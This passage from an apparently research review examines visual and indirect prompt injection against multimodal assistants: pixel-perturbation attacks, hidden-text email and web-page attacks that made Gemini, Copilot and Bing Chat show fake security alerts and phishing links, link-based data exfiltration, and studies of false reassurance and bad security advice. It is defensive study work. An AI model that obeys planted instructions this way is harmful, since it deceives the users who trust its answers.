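Zhang and colleagues scored α and β separately, so they do not give the share of answers that passed both. If the link answers were as relevant as the average for the two attacks, then roughly 20% to 25% of LLaVA's answers contained the link and also responded properly to the question, as did 18% to 22% of MiniGPT-4's and 28% to 31% of InstructBLIP's. Most of the planted links therefore came with a proper answer, but a relevant answer can still contain a recommendation that looks out of place.

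The pixel changes made the models somewhat less accurate at recognizing what was in the pictures. When the researchers asked whether the correct label described the picture, LLaVA answered yes for 100% of the originals and 93% of the images altered to produce promotion or links. InstructBLIP's rate fell from 93% to 73%. A user might notice if the assistant became vague about what was in the photograph.

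Making the changes harder to see also weakened the attack. In the main results, each colour value could move by up to 13% of its range. At that limit, images designed to make MiniGPT-4's answers positive in tone succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 18% for unaltered images. Halving the limit reduced the rate to 26%, which removed most of the effect. The researchers did not repeat this test with links. Bailey and colleagues made a model output a fixed sentence at a much tighter limit, which suggests that steering an answer while keeping it responsive to the question takes a larger change.

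Images meant to make LLaVA's answers negative raised the share of negative answers only from 3% to 5%, and on InstructBLIP the share fell. A positive tone, which is closer to what false reassurance would need, was easier to produce on all three models.

A pixel change can also alter a model's answers to some questions but not others. Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, used this to protect privacy. They altered 200 photographs so that BLIP-2, another open model, would reply "unknown" to intrusive questions, such as the age of the person shown, but still answer ordinary ones. The model replied "unknown" to 93% of the intrusive questions and kept its original answer to 92% of the others, although the search for the pixel changes had used only a small part of either set. A phisher could use the same selectivity to make an image that adds a link only to answers about money.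 The image would look harmless to anyone who checked it by asking for a description.

### Why exact strings transfer badly

All these success rates come from white-box attacks. Against most commercial assistants, the image would have to transfer from an open model.

Zhang and colleagues made images on one version of MiniGPT-4 and tested whether they could also change the tone of other models' answers. They did not test whether images meant to insert links would transfer. Images meant to produce a positive tone raised the share of positive answers from 13% with unaltered images to 47% on LLaVA, and from 11% to 31% on InstructBLIP. The images failed to steer GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the test. Its share of positive answers fell from 28% to 23%, and images meant to make its answers negative raised the negative share only from 5% to 6%. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may first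 process images in some unknown way, or that GPT-4o's encoder may be too different from MiniGPT-4's. They reported results for the best of ten saved versions of each image, so an attacker who could not test on the target model should expect a lower success rate.

Success with tone says little about links, because an enormous number of different answers count as positive. The image only has to tip the balance towards one of them. For a link, every token has to be right, and the probabilities multiply:

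P(string) = P(t₁) × P(t₂) × … × P(t_L)

The probability that a model produces a given sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If an image makes each token of a 20-token sentence 99% probable on the model it was made for, and that model samples tokens according to their probabilities, it will produce the whole sentence 82% of the time. If the effect is a little weaker on another model, where each token is 80% probable, the whole sentence will appear only about 1% of the time, while a one-token label would still appear 80% of the time. These percentages don't apply to systems that always choose the most probable token, but their output will still differ from the intended sentence if another token is more probable at even one position.

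The probabilities can differ between models for many reasons. Chen and colleagues point out that models split text into tokens differently, use different conversation formats and choose the next token in different ways. The user's question also makes another answer more likely. Even when Chen and colleagues fitted images to three open models at once, with no limit on the pixel changes, the images never produced the required output on other models.

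When Bai and colleagues showed InstructBLIP the images they had made on BLIP-2, its answers to the intrusive questions changed in 54% of cases, but it gave the reply they had chosen in only 10%. The best of the five techniques they tried for improving transfer raised that 10% to 17%. The chosen reply was a single word, considerably shorter than a web address.

Bailey and colleagues found no successful transfer for a full sentence. Images made on LLaVA never produced the malware sentence on BLIP-2, or vice versa. They then made one image for LLaVA and InstructBLIP together, which worked 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 81% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2. It did lower the loss on BLIP-2 from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If this was the usual average per token, the typical probability of each correct token rose from under 1% to between 2% and 5%, which is still far too low to produce a sentence.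 Bailey and colleagues hoped that fitting an image to more models would help.

### Newer attacks and closed models

Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that such an attack works on closed models, in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*. Their attack, CoTTA, adds very faint lettering to the image, then changes the pixels to reinforce it. To choose the pixel changes without access to the target model, the researchers used openly available encoders that represent images and text as vectors in a shared space. They moved the altered image's vectors closer to those of the attacker's sentence and of a picture of that sentence. The attack changed no colour value by more than about 6% of its range.

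When Ding and colleagues asked for captions of 100 altered photographs, the attack succeeded 74% of the time on GPT-4o, 53% on GPT-5 and 81% on Gemini 2.5, but only 7% on Claude 4.5. The faint lettering contributed to this, as the rate on GPT-4o fell to 54% without it. The target sentences were harmless recommendations, such as searching for a machine-learning conference, and none of the paper's examples contains a web address.

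These figures are for what they call the hard criterion, which they describe as requiring the exact target sentence. In practice, a language model rated how similar the answer was to the target, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. The average scores were 0.34 on GPT-4o, 0.25 on GPT-5 and 0.35 on Gemini, so many of the answers must have resembled the target only loosely. A caption that mentioned some faint writing and quoted it might pass, although it would alert the user to the attack. A phishing link that matched the target this loosely would not take the user to the attacker's site.

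CoTTA did better in a second task, making the model answer science questions with "none of the above". It succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-4o, with an average similarity of 0.82, which suggests that nearly all the successes were close matches. But "none of the above" is a common answer to multiple-choice questions, so it is more like a wrong label than a web address. The result fits the pattern in the transfer tests, where short, common replies transfer more easily than exact, unusual ones. When Chen and colleagues tried CoTTA on newer models with stricter goals, its success rate never exceeded 10%.

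Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack*, report an average success rate of 66% for an attack called CrossMPI. They call the setting black-box, meaning that they made the images on a different model (the source) from the one they attacked, but the sources and all six targets were open models. The average uses the source model that worked best for each target. On one of the three sets of images, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against four of the five older models. Against Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the six, it succeeded 13% to 29% of the time, depending on the set.

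The CrossMPI attack changes how the model interprets both the question and the picture. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and Yang and colleagues found that it combines the question with the image in the middle layers. They altered each image so that the activity in those layers resembled the activity that a different question and image would produce. In one test, the user asks whether there is any cutlery in the picture, and the attack makes the model respond as if the question were about an animal and the picture showed a sheep.

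The attack shows impressive control over the answer, but phishing needs a different kind of control. The attack passes α by deliberately failing β, and a user who asked about cutlery would not be fooled by an answer about a sheep. The attacker must also know the exact question in advance, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

Perturbation payloads are a more practical threat to assistants that run on open models. Bailey and colleagues note that developers have built many products on such models. An attacker who finds out which model a product uses can download it and make images for it directly, so the attack doesn't have to transfer from another model. The image would still have to reach the assistant intact, since ordinary JPEG compression removed most of the effect in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Their link results also come from models released in 2023, and neither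 CoTTA nor CrossMPI tests links on newer ones.

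## Phishing links and fake security alerts in the answer

A payload in an image, whether lettering or altered pixels, influences the model before it writes anything, and the user sees only the answer. Between 2023 and 2026, security researchers got commercial assistants to show users a fake prize, false warnings about their accounts and links to pages an attacker could control. The four demonstrations described below show what a phishing answer looks like in a real product, but they all used text in emails or web pages, and only some of their findings apply to images.

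### The forms a phishing answer takes

Many assistants write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. A Markdown link contains the words to display and the address to open, but the interface normally shows only the words. An answer can therefore display the name of the user's bank on a link that opens someone else's site. Users can check the address by hovering over the link on a computer, but not on a phone, which has no pointer.

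A fake security alert warns the user of a problem with an account, such as a sign-in from an unknown device, and urges her to act immediately. She may be told to open a link or to call a phone number, where someone posing as support staff can ask for her password. A phone number is ordinary text, so it works even if the interface doesn't make it clickable, and a filter that looks for malicious web addresses will not catch it.

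An answer can also contain a QR code if the interface displays pictures from the web. The model writes the picture's address, and the interface fetches and displays the picture. If the user scans the code with a phone, the attacker's page opens there instead of on the device her employer may be protecting. This picture is part of the answer, whereas the picture in a visual injection is part of the input, and an attacker can use either without the other.

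The assistant can also ask for the credentials itself. There are many ways to word such a request, so it should be easier to plant than an exact address. But the attacker then has to get the user's reply out of the conversation, perhaps by making the assistant put it into a link, which again requires an exact address. Some attackers want an approval instead of a password. The Hacker News (2026) describes WebPromptTrap, an attack in which hidden instructions in an article made the BrowserOS browser produce a summary that tricked users into approving an authorization step. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

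### Which answers count as phishing

An assistant's answer is phishing if it presents a link, phone number, QR code or request as coming from a trusted party when it serves someone who wants the user's credentials, money or access. If that person also planted the instruction that produced the answer, the phishing results from an injection. Some answers meet only part of this definition.

If a planted instruction makes the assistant recommend a real shop's own website, the injection has worked, but the answer is closer to hidden advertising than to phishing because nobody is being impersonated. Laboratory tests with placeholder links are similar, since there is no fake page behind the links. Whether a link is phishing depends on who controls the page. A reputable domain doesn't rule it out, because anyone can rent space on a large cloud provider's servers and put a fake login page there.

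A login address that the model invented is an error rather than phishing. But if a criminal has registered that address in the hope that models will make this mistake, a user who follows the link becomes a phishing victim, even though nobody has injected anything. Attackers can also make their pages easier for an assistant to find. In August 2026 Antipov reported that a technique called generative engine optimisation (GEO) doubles the chances of phishing getting into ChatGPT's answers. A researcher therefore has to ask the same question with a clean copy of the image to show that the altered image caused a bad link. Zhang and colleagues did this, and their link never appeared in answers about the unaltered pictures.

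A model that reads a payload written in the picture may quote the phishing link to warn the user not to open it. This is a good answer, but a program that only searches for the address would score it as a successful attack. The scoring error is less likely with perturbation payloads, which contain no readable address for the model to report. Even a good warning carries some risk if the interface turns the quoted address into a working link.

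The hardest case is an answer that repeats the attacker's message without endorsing it or warning about it. If a user asks for a summary of a phishing email, the assistant may write that the sender wants her to call a number about her password. That summary is accurate and shows that the claim comes from the sender. The answer becomes phishing when the assistant presents the sender's claim as its own warning, as Gemini and Copilot did in the demonstrations below.

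### Bing Chat and the first demonstrations

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection and tried it on Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that ran on GPT-4. In the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, Bing Chat could read the page the user had open. The researchers put their instructions in a comment in the page's code, which browsers do not display. The test pages were files on their own computers, so no other user could come across the instructions.

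For the phishing test, the researchers instructed Bing Chat to convince the user that she had won an Amazon gift card and had to verify her account to claim it. They did not specify how to persuade her, but Bing Chat told her to hurry because the offer would soon end. In a separate test, they gave the model only a link and the aim of getting the user to follow it. The model made up a security alert, presenting the link as an urgent update for Edge that would protect her from hackers. Because the model can fill in such details itself, an attacker could use a short instruction, which is easier to hide in an image than a long one.

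Greshake and colleagues thought a less obvious version, in which Bing Chat suggested the link as further reading, was arguably more dangerous. The link looked natural because Bing Chat's normal answers also contained links. Zhang and colleagues later used altered images to plant links in the same way.

The instructions usually kept working for the rest of the conversation. In one session, a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans and job. After learning that the user was a journalist and getting a name, it offered a link to an exclusive website, with an access code based on that name. The user asked what the link was, and Bing Chat vouched for it. Asking a follow-up question is a natural way to check an odd recommendation, but the model answering it was still following the attacker's instructions.

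Greshake and colleagues did not measure a success rate, which they said would depend on what the user asked and on how convincing the model remained over several questions. They left that measurement for later studies. Their instructions often worked on the first attempt, but they warned that a model could promote a link too blatantly to be believable.

The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft. At the time, Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a jailbreak, but it followed the same kind of text on a web page. Microsoft's filters apparently did not cover the pages the assistant read.

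The researchers also tested an image on LLaVA, because they had no access to a version of GPT-4 that could read images. An instruction in the picture made LLaVA misidentify what the picture showed. The researchers believed this was the first example of a visual prompt injection. They expected their other attacks to be possible through images too, but the LLaVA example contained no link or alert.

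### The false Google warning in Gemini

In July 2025, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, published a similar attack on the version of Gemini built into Google's office software. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an email that contains an instruction in invisible text, such as white letters on a white background. The recipient sees an ordinary message. When she clicks the button to summarise it, Gemini also receives the hidden text and ends its summary with a warning that her Gmail password has been compromised, along with a phone number to call and a reference number.

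The attack needs no link or attachment, so a spam filter detects only harmless prose. The warning is also more believable because it concerns a Google account and appears inside a Google product. Figueroa gives no success rate. He rates the risk as moderate because an attacker could send the email in bulk but would still need recipients to ask for a summary and act on it.

Researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and in June 2025 Google listed defences it had built, including training on attack examples, classifiers that look for injected instructions, and the removal of suspicious web addresses. After 0DIN's publication, Google told Fox News that it was deploying updated safeguards. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reports that the company had updated its models to recognise injected instructions and block phishing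 links. Google also said that nobody had used the trick in real attacks, according to Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*.

Blocking links would not have stopped 0DIN's example, which used a phone number. To stop it, the model or a classifier would have to recognise the instruction, or another filter would have to catch the number in the answer. In a later post, Google wrote that a company cannot "solve" indirect prompt injection and then stop working on it.

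### Copilot in Outlook and Teams

The security company Permiso tried the same idea on Microsoft Copilot, asking it to summarise an email in three ways: through the "Summarize" button in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside the Outlook inbox, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting software. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published in March 2026, reports that the results differed between the three.

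When the email contained little besides an obvious instruction, Copilot detected the instruction and refused to summarize the email. Permiso then put the instruction at the end of a longer, more natural email. The Outlook button often gave a normal summary but sometimes included fragments of the injected text. The chat pane usually ignored the instruction or refused to follow it, but complied in some email programs. Teams was the most likely to write a normal summary and then add what the attacker wanted.

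A user whose request fails in Outlook may try again in Teams, where the attack works better. The comparison also shows that testing one product reveals little about another, even from the same company. Permiso did not publish the number of trials, so the size of the differences is unknown.

In the phishing version, Copilot wrote an accurate summary followed by a notice headed "Action Required". The notice reported a sign-in from an unrecognised device and gave a link for securing the account. As in the Gemini attack, the attacker could make the instruction that produced the notice invisible to the user reading the email.

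The link could also steal information without a fake login page. In one test, the hidden text made Copilot look up the user's recent Teams messages and put their content into the link's address. Opening the link would send that content to the attacker's server, even if the user closed the page immediately. Permiso says this depends on what Copilot is allowed to read, how the app displays links and what other protections the organisation uses.

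Permiso reported the problem on January 23, 2026, and Microsoft reproduced it within a week. Microsoft found that the way some apps displayed content and handled links had contributed to it. Microsoft had finished distributing fixes by March 11, and on March 12 it published the flaw as CVE-2026-26133 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Microsoft's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26133* (2026) rates the flaw "Important" and explains that a malicious email could make Copilot show "authoritative‑looking phishing messages". It lists fixes for 20 apps, all for phones and tablets except Outlook for Mac.

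Underhill (2026), in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, quotes Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher who found the flaw. Ahmeti was struck less by Copilot following the instructions than by how much more convincing the message became when it appeared in the assistant's own interface. Permiso did not test this impression on users. Underhill adds that the findings do not indicate widespread use of the flaw by criminals.

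### ChatGPhish and the summarised web page

Two months later, Permiso moved from email to the web. Its *ChatGPhish* describes a user who opens a web page in Firefox and asks ChatGPT to summarise it. The researchers first added instructions to the description of a software project on GitHub, then to an ordinary page about Kosovo on their own site. Both pages produced the same result, so the problem was not specific to GitHub. An attacker using this method doesn't need to get an email past a spam filter, but the attack works only if someone visits the page and asks for a summary.

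ChatGPT summarised the project correctly, then added a notice that a new device had joined the user's account, with a link to click. The interface did not show that the notice came from the web page. In another version, the notice contained a QR code. Permiso had stored the image of the code on Amazon's cloud service, and ChatGPT's interface fetched and displayed it in the answer. The code bypassed the usual protections on the user's computer, such as a password manager that will not fill in a password on the wrong site.

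When an answer displays a picture hosted on an attacker's server, the user's browser contacts that server to fetch it, even if she never scans or clicks anything. The server can then record her IP address, her browser type and the time the answer appeared. The attacker could use this information to find out who had asked ChatGPT about the page and send those people a more personal phishing message.

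Permiso gives no success rate for any version. OpenAI's response was much less clear than Microsoft's. Permiso reported the problem on April 29, 2026, and OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce it from the details provided. After Permiso sent a fuller report on May 1, OpenAI classified it as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an existing report. Permiso asked for further discussion on May 7 and published its findings on May 29. Permiso's timeline lists no fix. The duplicate label suggests that OpenAI already knew of the problem, but it is unclear whether the company planned to change anything.

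In TechNadu's interview *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*, Ahmeti argued that this was not fundamentally a problem with the model. He considers it well known that outside content can influence a model, and thinks the more important question is what the product does with the answer. The QR code and the tracking support his argument, because neither works if the interface blocks images from unknown addresses. The fake alert supports it less, because an interface that disabled every link and image would still show the alert's text, and an attacker could add a phone number, as in the Gemini attack.

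### What would be the same with an image

The four demonstrations have the same basic structure, which takes two short lines to write down:

answer = M(s, q, c)

screen = U(answer)

The model writes its answer from the system prompt, the user's request and outside content, which can be an email, a web page or an image. The interface then turns that answer into what the user sees. If the interface works only from the answer, it cannot treat an answer steered by an image differently from one steered by an email. An image that made ChatGPT write the same text as Permiso's web page did would then produce the same clickable link and QR code.

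This holds only within one product and one way of using it. A developer can design U to account for the content's source, for instance by disabling links in email summaries but not in ordinary chat. An uploaded photograph may also go through a different part of the product from a summarised page. Copilot's three interfaces gave different results for the same type of email, so an image attack would need a separate test in each place the assistant accepts images.

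The attacker's words would also still appear in the assistant's voice and layout. User studies are needed to measure how much this adds to their credibility, but the effect does not depend on whether the words came from an email or a picture. But the alert has to suit the conversation. A warning about a Gmail password fits well under a summary in Gmail, but would look strange after an answer about a share-price chart. It would seem much more natural if the user had uploaded a screenshot of a login error, perhaps one she found on a help forum while looking for people with the same problem.

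### What would be different

In the Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPhish attacks, the attacker knew the user would ask for a summary because the product offered one. A summary is also easy to add to, since it can end with any extra item and still seem complete. People ask far more varied questions about images, which makes attacks through images harder.

An instruction is easier to hide in an email than in an image. A reader can't see white text on a white background, but the model receives the characters whatever their colour. In an image, fading the letters usually makes them harder for the model to read too, unless the attacker can exploit image scaling.

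The model may also be less likely to follow an instruction in an image, as tests by Liu and colleagues showed. The hidden instruction in the Gemini email had a tag that made it look like a message from an administrator, and Figueroa believes this made the model more likely to follow it. A picture of such a tag reaches the model as visual tokens and may not have the same effect.

Attacks hidden in images are harder to filter than attacks hidden in text. A mail filter can search an email's code for invisible text, but it has to run OCR to find words in a picture, and distorted text like InkJect's can defeat OCR. According to The Hacker News, the Cisco researchers who studied small and blurred type found that small changes to the pixels could help a model recover the meaning of illegible text without making it readable to people. An OCR filter would detect only noise in such an image. A filter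 that checks the answer instead of the input would work equally well against emails and images, because the attacker's link appears in the answer as ordinary text.

None of the image attacks described in earlier sections made a commercial assistant give a phishing answer. The closest examples were the phishing message that Bagdasaryan and colleagues got from a research model and Goodside's shop discount, which involved no fake page.

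The Gemini and Copilot results would apply most directly to a picture inside an email. The attacker would again know that the user was likely to ask for a summary, the user would not need to look closely at the picture first, and the mail filter would find no hidden text in the message. But the instruction would reach the model only if the summary feature passed on embedded pictures as well as the email's text.

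## False security advice and false reassurance

False security advice sounds reasonable but makes the user less secure if she follows it, such as a suggestion to switch off two-factor authentication because it causes login problems. False reassurance is a statement that a dangerous message, page or file is safe. Unlike phishing, neither requires a link or impersonation, and the harm may come much later. Someone who turns off two-factor authentication in March may lose nothing until a criminal buys her stolen password in October, and she may never connect the loss to the advice.

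The delay also makes false advice less useful to many attackers. An outsider who plants a phishing link can get the password as soon as the user types it. If he plants bad advice instead, he gains nothing until he finds out who followed it and breaks in. False reassurance helps the attacker sooner, because it usually supports another deception already under way.

In Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit*, O'Shea (2025) describes a case with no image and no known attack on the model. O'Shea's partner had received an email warning that malware had infected her Android device, so O'Shea searched for the sender's address. Google's AI Overview, the AI-written answer above the search results, identified it as a legitimate address for Android security alerts. Google's press office later confirmed that the address was not connected to the company. O'Shea had followed the standard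 advice to check before acting, but the false answer made the scam more believable.

### A screenshot of a suspicious login page

People use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, according to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025). In one example, an OpenAI investigator pasted in a screenshot of a text message, and the model identified it as a scam. Google's Lens app offers a similar check for screenshots of messages (Google, 2025).

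Suppose a user follows a link to what looks like her bank's login page, becomes suspicious, and sends her assistant a screenshot to ask whether the page is safe. The phisher designed the page, and the user has uploaded the image of it to the assistant for him. He can also guess what she will ask, unlike the outsider who posted the share-price chart.

A copied logo and a notice about encryption in the screenshot may mislead a model just as they mislead a person. The screenshot can also contain a written payload addressed to the model, which makes it a visual injection. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) and *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) both found that attackers can change a model's phishing verdict through the content it is judging. A perturbation payload seems less practical here because the phisher doesn't control the screen size or how the user's device saves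 the screenshot.

Even without a payload, the screenshot may not contain enough information for a verdict. Bayes' rule shows how much the picture should change the model's estimate:

odds of phishing after seeing the image = odds before × P(image | phishing) / P(image | genuine)

If the phisher has copied the bank's page exactly and the screenshot leaves out the address bar, the image would look the same whether the page is real or fake, so it provides no evidence either way. The assistant should say that it can't tell and that the user should check the address.

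Experts often cannot tell from a message alone whether it is a scam. For *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,742 messages, largely from screenshots that they converted to text. Their experts labelled 29% of these "uncertain" because they needed details such as the sender's address or more about the link. Two of the larger models in the study, both now old, matched the experts' labels only 64% and 65% of the time. Labelling every message a scam would have matched them 47% of the time.

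Models detect phishing much better when they have the site's web address. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, gave several models the screenshot, web address and page code of 19,131 phishing sites and 243 genuine ones. The models could also answer that they were uncertain.

| Model | Phishing sites called phishing | Phishing sites called safe | Genuine sites called safe |
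|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 0.9% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 2.8% | 89.3% |
| Llama | 70.1% | 28.7% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 47.2% | 52.5% | 17.3% |

If half the pages people asked about were phishing pages, about 1.2% of GPT-4.1's "safe" verdicts would be wrong, compared with 24% of Llama's and 75% of DeepSeek-VL2's. GPT-4.1's users would have good reason to trust a "safe" verdict. But if phishers had a payload that made GPT-4.1 call one in five phishing pages safe, 21% of its "safe" verdicts would be wrong, and users would see no difference in the answers. The payload scenario is hypothetical, since Ji and Kim tested ordinary phishing sites rather than sites built to influence a model.

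Without an attack, the stronger models tend to be cautious. GPT-4.1 was uncertain about 22% of the genuine sites. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless English emails and 31% of harmless Bangla emails, but it caught every Bangla phishing email. An attacker who wants a model to give false reassurance has to overcome this caution.

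### "Safe", "turn this off" and silence

If the user's screenshot shows a fake page, the assistant helps the phisher most directly by saying the page is safe, because a user who was hesitating then types her password. Like false security advice, this answer needs no exact wording, and it responds to exactly what she asked. Convincing reasons are easy to find, since a good copy has most of the features of the genuine page. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a trial with security analysts that included a false "not malicious" verdict on a fake Microsoft 365 email. To support that verdict, the researchers reused the justification an AI tool had given for a genuine email.

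The assistant might instead tell her to disable a protection. For example, if her password manager doesn't fill in her password because the page's address is wrong, the assistant might say the password manager is faulty and suggest turning it off. This advice is probably harder for an attacker to induce, because she asked about the page and the assistant needs a reason to bring up her settings. But it can do more lasting damage than wrongly calling one page safe, because a disabled password manager won't protect her from later fake pages either, whoever made them.

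The assistant can also describe the page and explain how to sign in without mentioning any danger. If the user has asked whether the page is safe, a reply that lists only its normal features implies that it is, although this is not strictly false reassurance because the reply contains no false statement.

Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, found that false reassurance can come entirely from what an answer implies. He tested a Claude-based system on 69 cases in which an official US weather warning was in force. When the model could not see the warnings, 38% of its answers gave false reassurance, but none explicitly denied that there was a warning. Telling the model to disclose that it could not see warnings did not reduce the rate, which was 45%, though the difference could be due to chance. Giving it the warnings reduced the rate to zero. One person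 labelled all the answers, and the study covered weather, not phishing, but a model that sees a login page without its address also lacks the decisive fact.

In *AI can answer almost anything. But can it spot a scam?*, Squire directly measured how often AI assistants fail to warn users about scams. She works for F-Secure, a security company, which has published the test and all the results. Her team wrote 35 scenarios in which a person asks for help with a task without mentioning a scam, then added warning signs in three steps. ChatGPT and Gemini flagged about 95% of the fully described scams. However, in one scenario, the user wanted a faster way to scratch the coating off 20 gift cards to read the codes to a man on the phone, and both assistants offered tips every time and never warned her. In another, about a job forwarding parcels, ChatGPT gave a full warning in two runs and no warning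 in the third.

Other tests found missing warnings too. The password manager company 1Password tested how well six models warned users about threats, and their safety scores ranged from 35% to 92%. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a study in which only 9% of chatbot answers that showed shoppers a risky website warned against it. Google designed its Lens check to appear only when the system is highly confident in its response, so the lack of an assessment doesn't mean that a message is safe.

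Researchers can search answers for a planted link, but a missing warning is harder to attribute to an attack because ChatGPT sometimes omitted the warning without one. They therefore have to compare several answers about the altered image with several about a clean copy. If ChatGPT gives a warning in two out of three runs with the clean copy and never with the altered image, the alteration probably suppressed it.

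### Security advice without an attacker

Two studies from 2026 measured the quality of assistants' ordinary security advice, using text only. Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026), in *HelpBench*, adapted 450 questions from Reddit posts about privacy, safety and security, and collected five answers to each from 18 models. For every question, experts listed what a good answer should include and which harmful or misleading statements it should avoid. A model then scored the answers:

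score = (points for good content included + points for bad content avoided) / maximum points

The average score was 82%, and GPT-5.0 scored highest at 87%. Questions about scams were the easiest, with an average of 88%. But 14% of answers scored below 65%, ranging from 7% of GPT-5.0's answers to 36% of Qwen 3's. One question, about copying a file into an encrypted vault and securely deleting it, averaged 53%. The models correctly praised the vault but did not warn that the original file would still be on the computer. A user who followed their advice would think the file was protected, but anyone with access to the computer could still read the original.

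An answer can score well and still contain a dangerous sentence. In one of the published scoring lists, the factual points add up to 21 and the worst error deducts five, so an answer that made this error but got everything else right would still receive 76% of the factual points. An injected answer could similarly contain one harmful recommendation after several good ones, so the attack might barely change the result of a test of average quality.

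Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, took 270 requests for advice from logs of real conversations and gave each one to five models ten times. They counted a model's advice on a request as good if its ten answers averaged at least 7 out of 10. GPT-5.5 met this standard on 98% of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 94% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91%. The open models Qwen 3 and Llama 4 met it on 77% and 47%. Most users see only one answer, which can be bad even when the average is good.

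Highly rated answers sometimes contradicted each other. When the researchers asked whether HTTPS, the encrypted connection that browsers often mark with a padlock, makes a site safe, one Claude answer said that it guarantees both encryption and validation of the domain, while another said that it guarantees only encryption. A user worried about a login page who asks this question twice and gets different answers can't conclude that someone has tampered with the assistant, because answers can also contradict each other without an attacker.

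### Fifteen people and a misleading chatbot

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, tested whether 15 participants would act on bad advice from a chatbot. They define bad advice as coherent information that leads to harm without being factually incorrect. For example, telling someone that a password should be three characters long counts as bad advice, while calling a password a type of dog is just wrong. The distinction is less clear in practice, because their chatbot backed its advice with false claims, such as that modern practice no longer requires long passwords.

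The participants knew Windows but did not work in security, and they believed they were testing a new chatbot. Each played an employee setting up a laptop for working from home. The laptop was a virtual Windows machine whose activity the researchers could log. The five tasks covered passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, drive encryption and the automatic screen lock. The researchers had fine-tuned one version of Llama 3.2 to give good advice and another to give bad advice. Everyone used the good version for three tasks and then, without knowing it, the bad version for two. The task order varied, so each topic came with bad advice for some participants.

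Eight people followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none. Each person had two bad-advice tasks, so if the four each followed one piece of bad advice, participants would have completed 20 of the 30 tasks in the insecure way. Lit and colleagues report only 16. The lower count may leave out tasks that people said they had not finished, such as one in which a participant left his drive unencrypted.

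The table shows how many participants trusted or distrusted the bad chatbot on each topic. The researchers classified participants by their ratings from 1 to 5, and used comments and logs to decide how to classify those with middle scores.

| Topic | Bad advice | Trusted | Distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | Run several programs at once | 4 | 2 |
| Firewall | Open ports that should stay closed | 3 | 3 |
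| Password | Use a very short password or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| Screen lock | Turn it off or set the longest delay | 1 | 5 |

False advice about screen locks and encryption raised the most suspicion. Participants could see why an unlocked computer or unencrypted company data was a risk, even if they did not know how encryption works. They knew less about firewalls and antivirus software, so they had less reason to object. Some accepted the false advice about passwords, even though passwords are familiar to everyone. Lit and colleagues suggest that people are used to password rules differing between services, so one more change did not seem strange.

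The chatbot justified running more than one antivirus program by saying that one might catch malware another missed. Having several layers of defence is a sound security principle, but it doesn't apply well here because antivirus programs running at the same time can interfere with each other. Participants could not work this out from common sense. One called the idea "a smart move", while another rejected it because she had learned to use only one program.

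The antivirus advice may also have been easier to accept because it seemed to add protection, whereas following the advice on screen locks and encryption meant giving some up. Similarly, one participant said the extra firewall rules felt secure to him, although they made the computer less safe.

People who distrusted the advice often followed it. One participant had little confidence in the firewall instructions but followed them because she had no experience of her own to rely on. Another disliked AI and said that a chatbot should not be setting up people's computers, but opened the ports anyway. A third complained that the chatbot gave no good reason for its password advice, then made a password from a friend's name and a pet's name.

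The chatbot that gave bad advice still correctly told people where to find each Windows setting, which they tended to take as a sign that the advice was good too. One man's trust rating rose from two to three after the chatbot told him to disable the screen lock, apparently because its directions to the setting were right.

### From a fine-tuned chatbot to an injected image

Lit and colleagues measured what people do once bad advice has reached them. They did not test how often an attacker could get it there, and an image attack needs both:

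P(harmful action) = P(bad advice appears) × P(user follows it | it appears)

If an image planted bad advice in 10% of answers and 53% of users followed it, about 5% of users would take the harmful step. Fine-tuning made the rate of bad advice high because it changed the model's weights, which gave the chatbot a lasting tendency towards such advice. An image has to steer a model that normally gives good advice, and its influence may end when the user starts a new conversation.

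The participants had also asked for advice on the same settings that the chatbot recommended weakening. They could not upload images, so they never had to judge whether a recommendation fitted an image. Advice to disable the screen lock, like a fake alert, would have to suit the conversation, for instance by following a question about a screenshot of the Windows security settings.

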